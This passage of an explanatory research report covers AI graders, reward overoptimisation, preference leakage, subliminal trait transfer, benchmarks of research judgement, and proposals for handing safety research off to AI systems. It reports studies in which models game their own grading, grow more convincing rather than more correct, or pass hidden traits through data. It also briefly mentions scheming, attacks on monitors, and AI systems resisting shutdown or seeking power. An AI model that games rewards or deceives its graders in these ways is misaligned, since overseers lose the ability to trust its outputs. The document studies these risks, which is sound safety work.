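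Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RecurSE*, removed even the known winners from the reward. Their grader judges an answer against a list of criteria, and a copy of the same model scores the grader's reasoning from 0 to 4. That score is the only reward, and the researchers update the copy after every training step. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba:

| Test of the grader | Before training | Step 130 | End (step 200) |
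|---|---|---|---|
| Hard criteria | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| All criteria on similar tasks | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| HealthBench | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Professional tasks | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| Summaries (correlation with people) | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

A developer who watched only the hard criteria would have kept training while the grader got worse at everything else. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point with an index, which they calculated on 100 prompts with human-verified labels:

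index = [grader's accuracy + 2 × (1 − checker's error)] / 3

The checker's error counts twice because training compares the scores of two attempts, and either score can be wrong. The index peaked at 0.742 near step 130, with a 95% interval from 0.685 to 0.797. That interval is too wide to identify an exact step, but the other tests in the table, which the index didn't use, also support stopping early. Two other models declined much less by the end of training.

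The loop failed when the checker answered yes or no in the same format as the grader. The grader's share of yes verdicts rose from 73.0% to 79.1% and its reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70, but its accuracy stayed at 73%. The grader and checker were the same model, so training the grader to say yes more often made the checker say yes more often too. Switching the checker to a numerical score largely prevented this.

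Liu and colleagues then used the grader's verdicts to train another model, Qwen3.6-27B, which had scored 80.9% on GPQA, a test of hard science questions. Its score fell to 79.0% when the verdicts came from the untrained grader and rose to 81.5% when they came from the trained one. With the trained grader, the model also gained 1.6 and 2.4 points on two other tests. Chance could account for some of these small differences.

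### Random and systematic errors

As an illustration, suppose each generation of graders copies the previous generation's yes-or-no labels but flips 5% of them at random. A second flip corrects the first, so accuracy after n generations is

accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2 × 0.05)ⁿ

After five generations it is about 80%, and after twenty it is about 56%, barely better than guessing.

This is close to the worst case, because it assumes that each student memorises its teacher's mistakes. A student usually learns patterns that hold across many examples. If a teacher mislabels 50 of 1,000 similar answers at random, the student can still learn the right rule from the other 950 and end up more accurate than its training labels. But if the 50 are bad answers that the teacher passed because they contained a table, "pass answers with tables" fits the labels better than the right rule does. More labels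 from the same teacher help the student ignore random mistakes, but they reinforce a systematic mistake like this one.

Goel and colleagues studied how much students learn from imperfect teachers in what researchers call weak-to-strong training, where a weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained every pair on 15 language tasks. The supervisors had already had training on each task. These are the average accuracies:

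| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The students outperformed their supervisors. Goel and colleagues looked at the test items that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right. A student trained on the supervisor's labels got 71.9% of these right, so it had not simply copied the supervisor's mistakes. On items that the supervisor got right but the student trained on correct labels got wrong, it got 42.2% right, which suggests that it had also learned things it would not have learned from correct labels alone.

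Students improved more when their supervisor made errors that differed from their own. The correlation between improvement and the two models' similarity, measured by CAPA, was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, so similarity explains only part of the pattern. The remaining effect makes sense because a student that makes different mistakes already has knowledge that conflicts with some of the supervisor's wrong labels, and the supervisor's right labels correct some of the student's errors. The labels reinforce any mistake that both models make. A developer who trains each grader on the verdicts of a closely related model will therefore have trouble removing the errors they share.

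### Using a grader as a reward

A grader that is good enough to measure models may still be unfit to train them. Suppose a grader gives full marks to any answer that cites an invented source, and 1% of ordinary answers do. If we use it only to measure models, it misjudges that 1%. But a model trained on its marks can learn to invent a source every time, and the grader will then misjudge every answer.

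Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured this effect in 2022. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the typical result, which researchers call overoptimisation. The score from the smaller reward model keeps rising, while the true reward rises for a time and then often falls. When Gao and colleagues simply picked the highest-scoring of several answers, the true reward roughly followed this curve:

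true reward = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows what can happen when a language model grades its own training. Qwen3-4B answered school maths problems and judged its answers without a key. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. The model had to answer without working through the problem, which deliberately kept its accuracy low. Zhou checked the results against an answer key that played no part in the training:

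| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that Qwen3-4B accepts | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that are correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers that Qwen3-4B accepts | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Wrong answers that Llama 3.1 8B accepts | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Wrong answers that Gemma 3 12B accepts | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Wrong answers that all three accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The grader was already poor, accepting a percentage of answers about 51 points higher than the percentage that were correct. Training widened the gap to about 74 points. It also made the wrong answers more convincing to models from other companies, which had no role in the training. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with everything else the same, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap hardly changed.

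The gap depends on how many wrong answers there are to accept:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

The gap can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason normally and was right about 84% of the time, the gap after training was only 8.6 points. Today's best models rarely fail school maths, so they would have little to exploit in this experiment. The risk is greater on tasks that a model still often gets wrong.

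Zhou found a remedy that works for questions with a single answer. When the grader had to recompute the answer while judging the proposed one, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, although it could solve about 93% of those problems by itself. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted 1.2%. In 2023, GPT-4 had also graded maths better when it could refer to a solution it had already written. The problem did not return when this stricter grader was used as the reward in training. But the method relies on an exact comparison between two answers, so it can't be used on an essay or a research plan.

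### Preference leakage

Developers often train a model on text from a strong model such as GPT-4o, then use the same model to grade the newly trained one. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested in *Preference Leakage* whether this inflates the grade. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the three copies against each other.

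For each student, they compared its win rate under the related judge with its average win rate under both judges in the pair:

inflation = (win rate under related judge − average win rate) / average win rate

The preference leakage score is the average inflation for the two students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that, so the inflation is 20%. If the inflation for Gemini's student is also 20%, the score is 20%.

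These are the scores for GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how each judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same company and series | 8.9% |
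| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a student of the judge wrote the training data for another student. The judge's preference for its descendants was therefore almost as strong after an extra generation. If the two judges favor their own students equally, a score of 23.6% means that each gives its own student about 62% of the wins and the other's student about 38%.

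The effect varies between pairs of models. The score was about zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but 16.4% for Llama 3.3 and Gemini. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the students learned from the large models' choices between two answers instead of imitating their text. Training on a model's grades therefore seems to pass on much less of its preferences than training on its writing does, at least in a single round.

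Hiding authorship would not have helped, because the judges could hardly recognise their students' work. They were right 30% to 53% of the time, mostly around or below chance. But Li and colleagues trained a small classifier that told the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the training had left a consistent trace. Part of that trace was style. In a version of the test with newer judges, the GPT-4o and Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. Leakage grew steadily with the share of training data that came from the related model, and it did not clearly disappear below any particular share.

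### Traits in unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits that its training data doesn't visibly contain. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in a 2025 paper. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) sets out the usual experiment:

1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example.
2. The teacher answers prompts that have nothing to do with cats, often by continuing lists of numbers.
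3. A filter removes anything that visibly refers to cats.
4. The researchers train a fresh copy of the teacher's base model on the remaining answers and ask it for its favourite animal.

The student then names cats more often than the base model does. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect was reliable with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B. In the original experiments, the effect occurred only when teacher and student had the same base model or base models that behaved alike. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may instead acquire a trait related to the teacher's.

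Researchers still disagree about how widely this applies. In the 2026 paper on LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through a small set of added parameters, the effect disappeared when researchers trained all the parameters. In other work, researchers have passed traits between different types of model by using ordinary language instead of numbers. These experiments also passed traits through text, which contains far more information than a pass or fail verdict. The risk is probably higher for a grader trained on an earlier grader's written explanations than for one trained on its marks.

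### Several generations

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed one trait through ten generations of models. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, had each one generate number sequences, and kept only digits and punctuation. Each later generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained on the previous generation's numbers. The three owl-trained models mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The next generation did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Vo and colleagues had selected two of the three owl-trained models because the filter kept most of their output, so these rates may be higher than usual.

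The trait was also easy to miss for a developer who tested only the students' answers. When the researchers removed the default instructions that accompanied training, none of the tenth generation's 180 answers mentioned owls. But on every prompt, the models' internal activations still differed from the original's in the same direction as the owl-loving teachers' did. Adding a tenth-generation student's shift to the original model's activations made that model mention owls, even without the default instructions.

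*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's traits grow stronger when each generation is trained on text from the one before. The first models were given one of seven traits, including sycophancy and superstitious optimism. When every generation started from the original model and imitated its predecessor, traits mostly held steady or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents, a trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 runs. The writing usually got worse when a trait grew, and one model ended up repeating emojis.

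The exception was preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. Roe and colleagues always marked the latest model's answer as better than the original model's and continued training the same model from round to round. Traits then grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, while the answers stayed mostly coherent. Starting each round from the original model stopped most of the growth. The labels in this setup pushed the model towards the trait, so it doesn't show that real preference data would have the same effect. But a grader that consistently rewards flattery would push a model towards flattery in the same way.

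Both studies add a trait that the original model lacks, and restarting each generation from that model weakens the trait. There is no reason to expect an error that the original model already makes to fade in the same way.

### Anchor labels

To keep a chain of graders from drifting, a developer can mix in anchor labels, which are fresh verdicts from people or from something verifiable. As an illustration, suppose each generation inherits its predecessor's bias and adds 2 points of its own, and a share s of its training labels are unbiased anchors that pull the average back:

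new bias = (1 − s) × (old bias + 2)

The bias stops growing when the old and new values are equal, which happens at 2(1 − s)/s.

| Share of anchor labels | Bias after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | No limit |
| 10% | 1.8 | 7.4 | 11.7 | 18 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Even a few anchors limit the bias, but when they are scarce the limit is high, and the first generation's bias is a poor guide to how large the bias will become. With 10% anchors, the first generation is off by only 1.8 points, but the bias approaches 18 points over later generations. Real training won't follow the formula exactly, and the anchors help only if they are correct about the errors in question.

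In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested a related remedy over four rounds. In each round, a large reward model, standing in for human raters, labelled the latest language model's answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a new, smaller reward model on those labels and optimised the language model against it. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but a little remained after the fourth, and most methods gained little after the third. Combining all the earlier labels with the new ones worked far better than the alternatives. Restarting the language model each round was the more dependable choice here too, though it limited how far the model could improve. The models were tiny by current standards; the language model had 410 million parameters.

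The anchors also have to cover current answers. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained graders on maths answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. All nine combinations of grader and training method did worse on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the newer answers improved accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so part of the loss came from outdated training data, though newer answers may also be harder to grade. Even without retraining, a grader can come to agree less with people when the cases it grades change, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls judge drift.

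### How many human labels a grader can save

Fresh labels are expensive, so a developer will want to use as few as possible. One method is to have the grader mark thousands of answers, have people mark a small sample of the same answers, and use the difference to correct the grader's average:

corrected score = grader's average + average of (human mark − grader's mark) on the sample

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much this can save. With unlimited marks from the grader and the best possible weighting,

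human labels needed = labels needed without a grader × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's marks and the true ones. They prove that when marks are pass or fail and the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, ρ² can't exceed one half. The grader therefore saves at most half the human labels, however many answers it marks.

An example with 100 two-option questions shows why. Suppose the model and the grader each get 90 right, and the grader passes an answer when it matches its own. At best, the grader is right on all 10 questions that the model got wrong, and fails those answers. Its own 10 mistakes then fall on questions that the model got right, so it fails those answers too, and half of its 20 fails are wrong. In this best case ρ² is 0.44, and a developer who would have needed 1,000 human labels without the grader needs about 556 with it. If the grader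 gets only 80 questions right, the developer needs about 741 labels at best. Each error that the grader shares with the model makes its grades less useful.

In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, savings of more than half were rare and appeared only when the best models of the time graded much weaker ones. Even a grader that agrees with the true marks 90% of the time can overstate or understate a model's score by 10 points, so only a gap of more than 20 points between two models guarantees the right order. To separate models that are 2 points apart without human correction, the grader would have to agree with the true marks more than 99% of the time on each.

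The limit applies when a student model outperforms the model that trained it, as Goel and colleagues' students did, and the developer uses the older model to grade it. If the developer would otherwise need 1,000 human labels to measure the student, using the older model can't reduce that number below 500. The limit doesn't apply when grading is easier than answering, such as when the grader can run a program to see whether it works.

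## Judging research proposals, where experts often disagree

No program can test whether a research proposal deserves months of work, so research organisations ask experts, who often disagree. Models will face the same choices if they take over AI safety research, which some researchers see as a route to handoff. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models make these choices by asking them which of two safety proposals an experienced researcher preferred. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the researcher's choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for random guessing.

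### How the researchers came to agree

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. One proposal was to measure whether a model attacks a monitoring system more successfully after seeing side effects of the monitoring, such as delays. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four people reading each set of three. Each reader rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong, discussed the set with a partner, and then revised the scores.

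Baig and colleagues compared each reader's preferences with those of the two readers in the other pair, who had not heard that conversation:

| Reader's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

At first, the experts agreed barely more often than chance. Discussion alone didn't help, and strong confidence alone helped only a little. Discussion and strong confidence together raised agreement to 68%, though that figure is based on 65 comparisons and could easily be off by 11 points. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, so the conversations seem to have done more than cancel out random variation.

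Fable 5 sorted summaries of 129 disagreements by cause. Some were easy to fix. In 17%, one reader had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one reader didn't know about earlier work. A little more conversation won't settle the 23% in which readers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, or the 21% in which they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

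To get clearer cases, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident reader had scored at least two points apart. They also paired proposals written for different questions, which gave them many more pairs to choose from. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. After they limited each proposal to ten pairs, 92 pairs remained, covering 50 proposals.

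For many of these pairs, no single outside reader had scored both proposals, so the researchers drew one outside reader's score for each proposal and checked whether the proposal labelled as better had the higher score. It did in 77% of the 85 pairs that produced a clear preference. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one outside reader had scored both proposals. Agreement also depended on which pairs were dropped, ranging from 70% to 82% when they were dropped at random.

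The 77% figure covers only the unusually clear comparisons, where readers were strongly confident after discussion, and these were fewer than a fifth of the total. A model used to screen proposals would also have to judge the rest. On those, the experts agreed with each other about half the time, so there is no human standard to measure the model against.

Leaving out the filters can also make a model look better than it is. In a separate exercise without discussion or confidence ratings, researchers compared proposals from the same Opus 4.6 system with reworded human ones. The readers agreed with each other only about 50% of the time, which is what random choices would produce. Random choices would also have the model winning about half the time, so its win rate of about 50% doesn't show that its proposals were as good as the human ones.

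### Near-chance scores from strong models

Each model saw the readers' scoring guide and predicted a particular reader's preference. Baig and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders of the proposals, and over prompts with and without the research question. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came second with 59%. Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, although both were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

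Fable 5's 60% is weak evidence of skill by itself. A guesser would reach that score, about 55 correct answers out of 92, roughly 4% of the time, and the best of 19 guessers would reach it about half the time. Two other results are stronger evidence. Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest, and it scored 69% on the 74 pairs from different questions when it could see the questions. If those pairs were independent, a guesser would score that high about once in a thousand tries, but they overlap somewhat because some proposals appear in up to ten of them.

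On the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 scored 31%. Sixteen of the 19 models scored below 50% on these pairs when shown the question. Their written explanations suggest that this was because they often chose the proposal that answered the question more closely, although under the scoring guide readers were supposed to judge the proposals' content instead. Hiding the question raised the average score of five leading models on these pairs by 17 points.

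Fable 5's score on pairs from different questions fell from 69% to 61% when the question was hidden, so hiding it isn't a general remedy. Also, 18 pairs are too few to measure the bias precisely.

The ranking of models also depended on the prompt. When Baig and colleagues asked the models for their own opinions instead of a prediction about a reader, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%. Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, also reached 62%, but mostly because it did well on pairs containing the four most common proposals. Without those pairs, it scored 53%, compared with 62% for Opus 5 and about 70% for people.

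Newer models were not clearly better. In the main test by Baig and colleagues, Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%, while the seven models released in July 2026 scored between 48% and 59%. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses at random will usually score between 40% and 60%, so a score slightly under 50% doesn't show that a model judges worse than chance.

### How many pairs a promotion would need

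Suppose a developer wants to let a model choose between proposals if its true score is no more than 5 points below the researchers' 77%. This calls for a non-inferiority test. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of passing a model that really scores 77%, the number of pairs is about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.77 × 0.23 / 0.05² ≈ 440

The first two numbers come from the normal distribution and set the 5% and 80%. With only 92 pairs, a model would have to get about 74 (80%) right to pass. A model exactly as good as the researchers would pass only about a quarter of the time.

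With a wider margin, the test needs fewer pairs, about 110 at 10 points and about 27 at 20 points. Calderon and colleagues use a 20-point margin for replacing experts, but here that would let a model pass with a true score just above 57%, which is hard to defend when a coin toss gets 50%.

Even the estimate of 440 pairs is optimistic, because it assumes the researchers' 77% score is exact. If the developer has to measure that score on the same pairs, and the model's errors are unrelated to the researchers' errors, the number needed doubles to about 880. Using the same proposal in many pairs raises it further.

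Each researcher spent 150 minutes reading and discussing every 15 proposals, which comes to about 90 hours for all the readers together. At the same yield, 440 pairs would take about 430 hours, or eleven working weeks for one person. That is still a small amount of work for a company thinking of letting a model direct its safety research.

The developer would also need more readers. Six people supplied all the labels for the 92 pairs, and one of them supplied 38. More labels from the same six would show more precisely how well a model matches their taste, but not whether other safety researchers share that taste.

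A judge can score higher than 77%. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each researcher finds it 87% of the time, independently of the others. Two researchers will then agree on 77% of pairs (0.87² + 0.13²), and a judge that is always right will match the labels on 87%. A model that scored well above 77% might therefore be a better judge than a typical researcher in the study.

### Hurried readers and the missing right answer

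The readers had about ten minutes per proposal, six alone and four in discussion, which is very little for deciding how two people should spend four months. The models had no partner to talk to, so the comparison is between a model working alone and researchers who had discussed the proposals in pairs. A reasoning model might be able to argue both sides itself if it can think for long enough. Fable 5's improvement with more effort supports this, but none of the other models improved in both formats tested.

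Spending longer reading the proposals might change the labels as well as the models' scores. In December 2025, the researchers slipped two model-written proposals into a real selection round for Anthropic's fellowship programme. One ranked last and the other 37th of 74, and none of the selectors noticed that a model had written them. Baig and colleagues attribute such results partly to good proposals and partly to the limits of quick review.

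A deeper objection is that the labels record what researchers preferred, and nobody has carried out the projects to see which were worth doing. The models and the researchers also seem to have been looking for different things. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' own choices correlated strongly with their judgments of importance (0.56 to 0.83), but the researchers' choices correlated only weakly with those judgments (0.07 to 0.23). The researchers' choices correlated more with the models' judgments of novelty (0.36 to 0.51).

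A model that gives importance more weight than these researchers do will lose points, whether or not that weighting is right. A high score would still be useful to a developer who wants quick feedback like these researchers', but it would be much weaker evidence that the model picks research that works.

Other gold labels also have problems. *TastyBench* (2025) asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations, and the leading models did badly. The paper suggests that citation speed may be a flawed measure of good research. A paper on a fashionable topic can collect citations quickly even if it isn't very good.

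### SoundnessBench: peer review as the label

Experts should agree more easily on whether an experiment can test its hypothesis than on the broader question of whether it is worth running. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and used a model to extract the hypothesis and experimental plan from each, without the results. It used the conference reviewers' soundness scores as labels, keeping only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed and dropping those with middling scores. Twelve models then judged each plan sound or unsound.

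With an ordinary prompt, the models approved nearly everything. A stricter prompt told them to assume a plan was unsound unless it was clearly strong. The first two rows below are averages over the 12 models, and the last row follows from them:

| | Ordinary prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Unsound plans approved | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Sound plan chosen from a sound–unsound pair | 59% | 58% |

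The last row assumes that we pick the plan the model approved and toss a coin if it gave both plans the same verdict. On average, the strict prompt made the models approve far fewer plans but hardly changed how well they told good from bad. Out of 50 sound and 50 unsound plans, they would approve about 46 sound and 37 unsound ones with the ordinary prompt, and about 18 and 10 with the strict one. A laboratory with money for only a few projects might prefer the strict prompt, but would reject nearly two-thirds of the sound plans by using it.

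The models differed greatly, which the average doesn't show. GPT-5.4 was the best judge under the ordinary prompt, but it rejected every plan under the strict one. Its score on the measure in the last row fell from 70% to 50%, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 63% to 69%.

The reviewers had seen the full papers, so some may have marked a paper down for results that the models never saw. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans these researchers judged unsound. Only one researcher judged each plan, which makes the judgments less reliable, but missing results don't explain most of the problem. The newest of the 12 models date from early 2026, and later ones may do better.

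### Research that can be scored

Models do far better when they can test by experiment whether an idea works. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten alignment failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy, and had them invent training methods to reduce each one without much loss of general ability. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat the researchers' ideas. The agents' methods did more than raise the original scores, since they also worked on a benchmark held back from the agents, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on.

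*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments once someone has set the problem. The model proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. A model scores 2 if it matches an expert's result with half the compute. Across eight tasks, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 against the best human attempt on each. The uncertainty range is 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead might be small. It cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did.

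These results are consistent with the near-chance scores on TASTE. In both studies, people had already chosen the problem and the measure of success, and the models could learn from each failed attempt. Under those conditions, an agent with poor judgement can still succeed by trying many ideas and keeping whatever raises the score. On TASTE, a model gets one guess and no feedback, and many questions in AI safety are like that, especially those about how future systems will behave. A developer who let a model choose research projects because it had done well on measurable ones would be relying on a skill that neither study tested.

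A developer could gather some of the missing evidence by having agents carry out both proposals in a sample of pairs, then asking researchers to label which results taught them more. Researchers may still disagree about which results matter, but they would no longer have to predict in ten minutes whether a technique would work.

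## Proposals for letting AI systems judge the safety of their successors

A developer that relies on an AI system to certify its successor may be handing off both trust and decisions. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, distinguishes between the two. A developer hands off trust when an AI system could do serious harm if it chose to, and the developer counts on it not to. It hands off decisions when the AI system in effect makes the choices, even if a person still signs off on them.

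People already hand off both trust and decisions to AI on a small scale. A programmer who uses AI-written code without being able to spot a hidden security hole has handed off some trust. One who accepts every suggestion about how to organise the code has handed off some decisions. At the extreme, handing off trust means that an AI system could take over the world if it tried, and handing off decisions means that it settles society's most important questions while officials approve its answers. The AI Futures Project compares these officials to a child king whose vizier runs the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but someone trying to predict whether the kingdom will go to war would learn more by studying the vizier.

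A trustworthy AI system may still be a bad choice to make decisions. A charity's board might be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never lie to it, but still reject the candidate for wanting to take more risks than the board does. The AI Futures Project expects companies and governments to trust AI systems too early and to wait too long before letting them make decisions.

One commenter on the draft objected that neither kind of handoff has a clear threshold. The draft counts a system of rival AI models that watch each other as a form of trust handoff, but also suggests such a system as a way to avoid trust handoff. A company's employees could together destroy it, yet we wouldn't normally say that the shareholders had handed them trust. Without a threshold, nobody can show that a forecast of trust handoff by some date was wrong. The draft calls both kinds a matter of degree,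 and its authors said they were somewhat dissatisfied with the terms. The commenter suggested describing how much oversight remains instead. This is easier to specify for a grader, since a developer can report what share of its verdicts people check and who can overrule the grader.

Another commenter proposed a third term, epistemic handoff, for a president who makes every decision but bases them all on an AI system's briefings. A company's managers would be in much the same position if they approved a new model after reading a safety assessment that AI agents wrote.

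### Clymer's plan for passing the buck

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that people in his field should aim to safely replace themselves with AI systems and leave superintelligence to those systems. He says a developer has "passed the buck" once AI agents do most of its software research and human oversight has little effect on safety. This can happen without anyone choosing it. He imagines agents that finish 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day while a person approves the deployments. Checking that work at ten minutes per task would take more than 200 full-time reviewers, so one person's approval would provide little oversight.

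Clymer describes three strategies, which give the first trusted system, M_1, different jobs:

| Strategy | M_1's job |
|---|---|
| One-time handoff | Do all the remaining work of making superintelligence safe |
| Iterated handoff | Build a more capable successor, M_2, and hand over to it |
| Advisor | Tell the developer whether to trust M_1 with a job like these |

He would combine them where possible. An advisor may be honest and a good forecaster, but a developer who hasn't thought through what the job involves won't know which questions the advisor should have considered.

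M_1 must meet the same two conditions whichever job it gets. It must be more capable than the people it replaces in every respect that matters for the job, and it must be more trustworthy. By this, Clymer means that M_1 will remain about as safe as it appeared in tests until the job is done. To check capability, a developer could interview M_1, work alongside it for months, and give it long projects with known results. For example, the developer could leave all AI safety research from 2024 out of the training data and ask M_1 to rediscover it. Clymer expects capability to be the easier condition to check, but that may be too optimistic for research judgement, since most models scored close to chance on TASTE.

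Clymer's standard is relative, requiring only that handing over be safer than leaving control with people, who might leak secrets, collude with a misaligned model or make mistakes. This resembles a non-inferiority test, but without an agreed measure of how safe either option is. He still thinks developers should check AI systems much more strictly than they check staff, because we have far more experience of people.

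His main argument for trust starts from the premise that M_1 behaves at least as safely as people do in tests. If it isn't faking, he argues, it should behave about as safely on similar work. The work will eventually go beyond what the tests cover, so M_1's agents have to keep testing each other with harder and harder tests. He compares their alignment to a ball in a bowl. Small changes push the ball away from the center, and the agents return it by noticing and correcting the problem before the next push. He says he doesn't know whether real systems would behave like this.

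Small steps don't reduce the total risk by themselves. If each of ten handoffs has an independent 2% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. If there are instead twenty handoffs, each half the size and with an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the total is still about 18%. Smaller steps help only if the risk per step shrinks faster than the step's size, as it would with the bowl.

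Clymer also requires that M_1's agents be no more likely to go wrong together than an agent and a person would be. If the agents are all copies of one model, a bad idea could spread through the whole population, whereas a human overseer might have noticed it. This condition is demanding because even models from different companies share many errors. Nobody has measured whether they would go wrong together in the way Clymer means.

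He also offers backup arguments. A developer might rely on AI agents that police each other, or reward agents for reporting misbehaviour. Or, under human supervision, an earlier system might research whether to trust M_1 until more work seemed unlikely to change the answer. People would then check samples of its records rather than all of them, which works only if they can judge each piece separately.

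### Greenblatt's conditions for deferring to AI

Ryan Greenblatt gives a fuller account of what such a system would need in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026). He defines full deference as having AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing outside threats and setting strategy. He thinks doing this in a hurry would be extremely risky and would much prefer more time for safety work, but he thinks a developer who can't get more time may have no better option.

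He would defer to a system only slightly more capable than the job requires, since more capable models are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. His target is roughly the level of top human experts in safety research. The system would have to foresee problems, make sensible decisions with little feedback, and handle questions closer to philosophy than to engineering. It would also have to accept correction and shutdown, avoid seeking power, and make a real effort on work that nobody can check. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's draft, he suggested that competence and effort on such work may be bigger obstacles than power-seeking. The system would have to keep all these qualities while perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies do the equivalent of decades of work.

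"Top human expert" is hard to use as a pass mark because the experts disagree. Carlsmith raises this problem in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), asking who decides what counts as top-level. Greenblatt replies that several well-known researchers with sharply different views would probably each have good enough judgement, and that poor choices within that range would mostly waste time. If so, a developer needs a test that rules out bad judgement, not one that measures agreement with a particular expert.

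Greenblatt proposes several kinds of behavioural test:

- **Analogous fields.** The system does research in a field that people understand better, such as string theory, possibly after training without the known results.
- **Trial work.** It does real safety research while people can still check much of it.
- **Narrow exams.** It tackles a few difficult conceptual problems, and people compare its reasoning with their own. Some safety organisations have unpublished research that it could try to reproduce.
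- **Traps.** It gets an easy chance to reach a goal by misbehaving.

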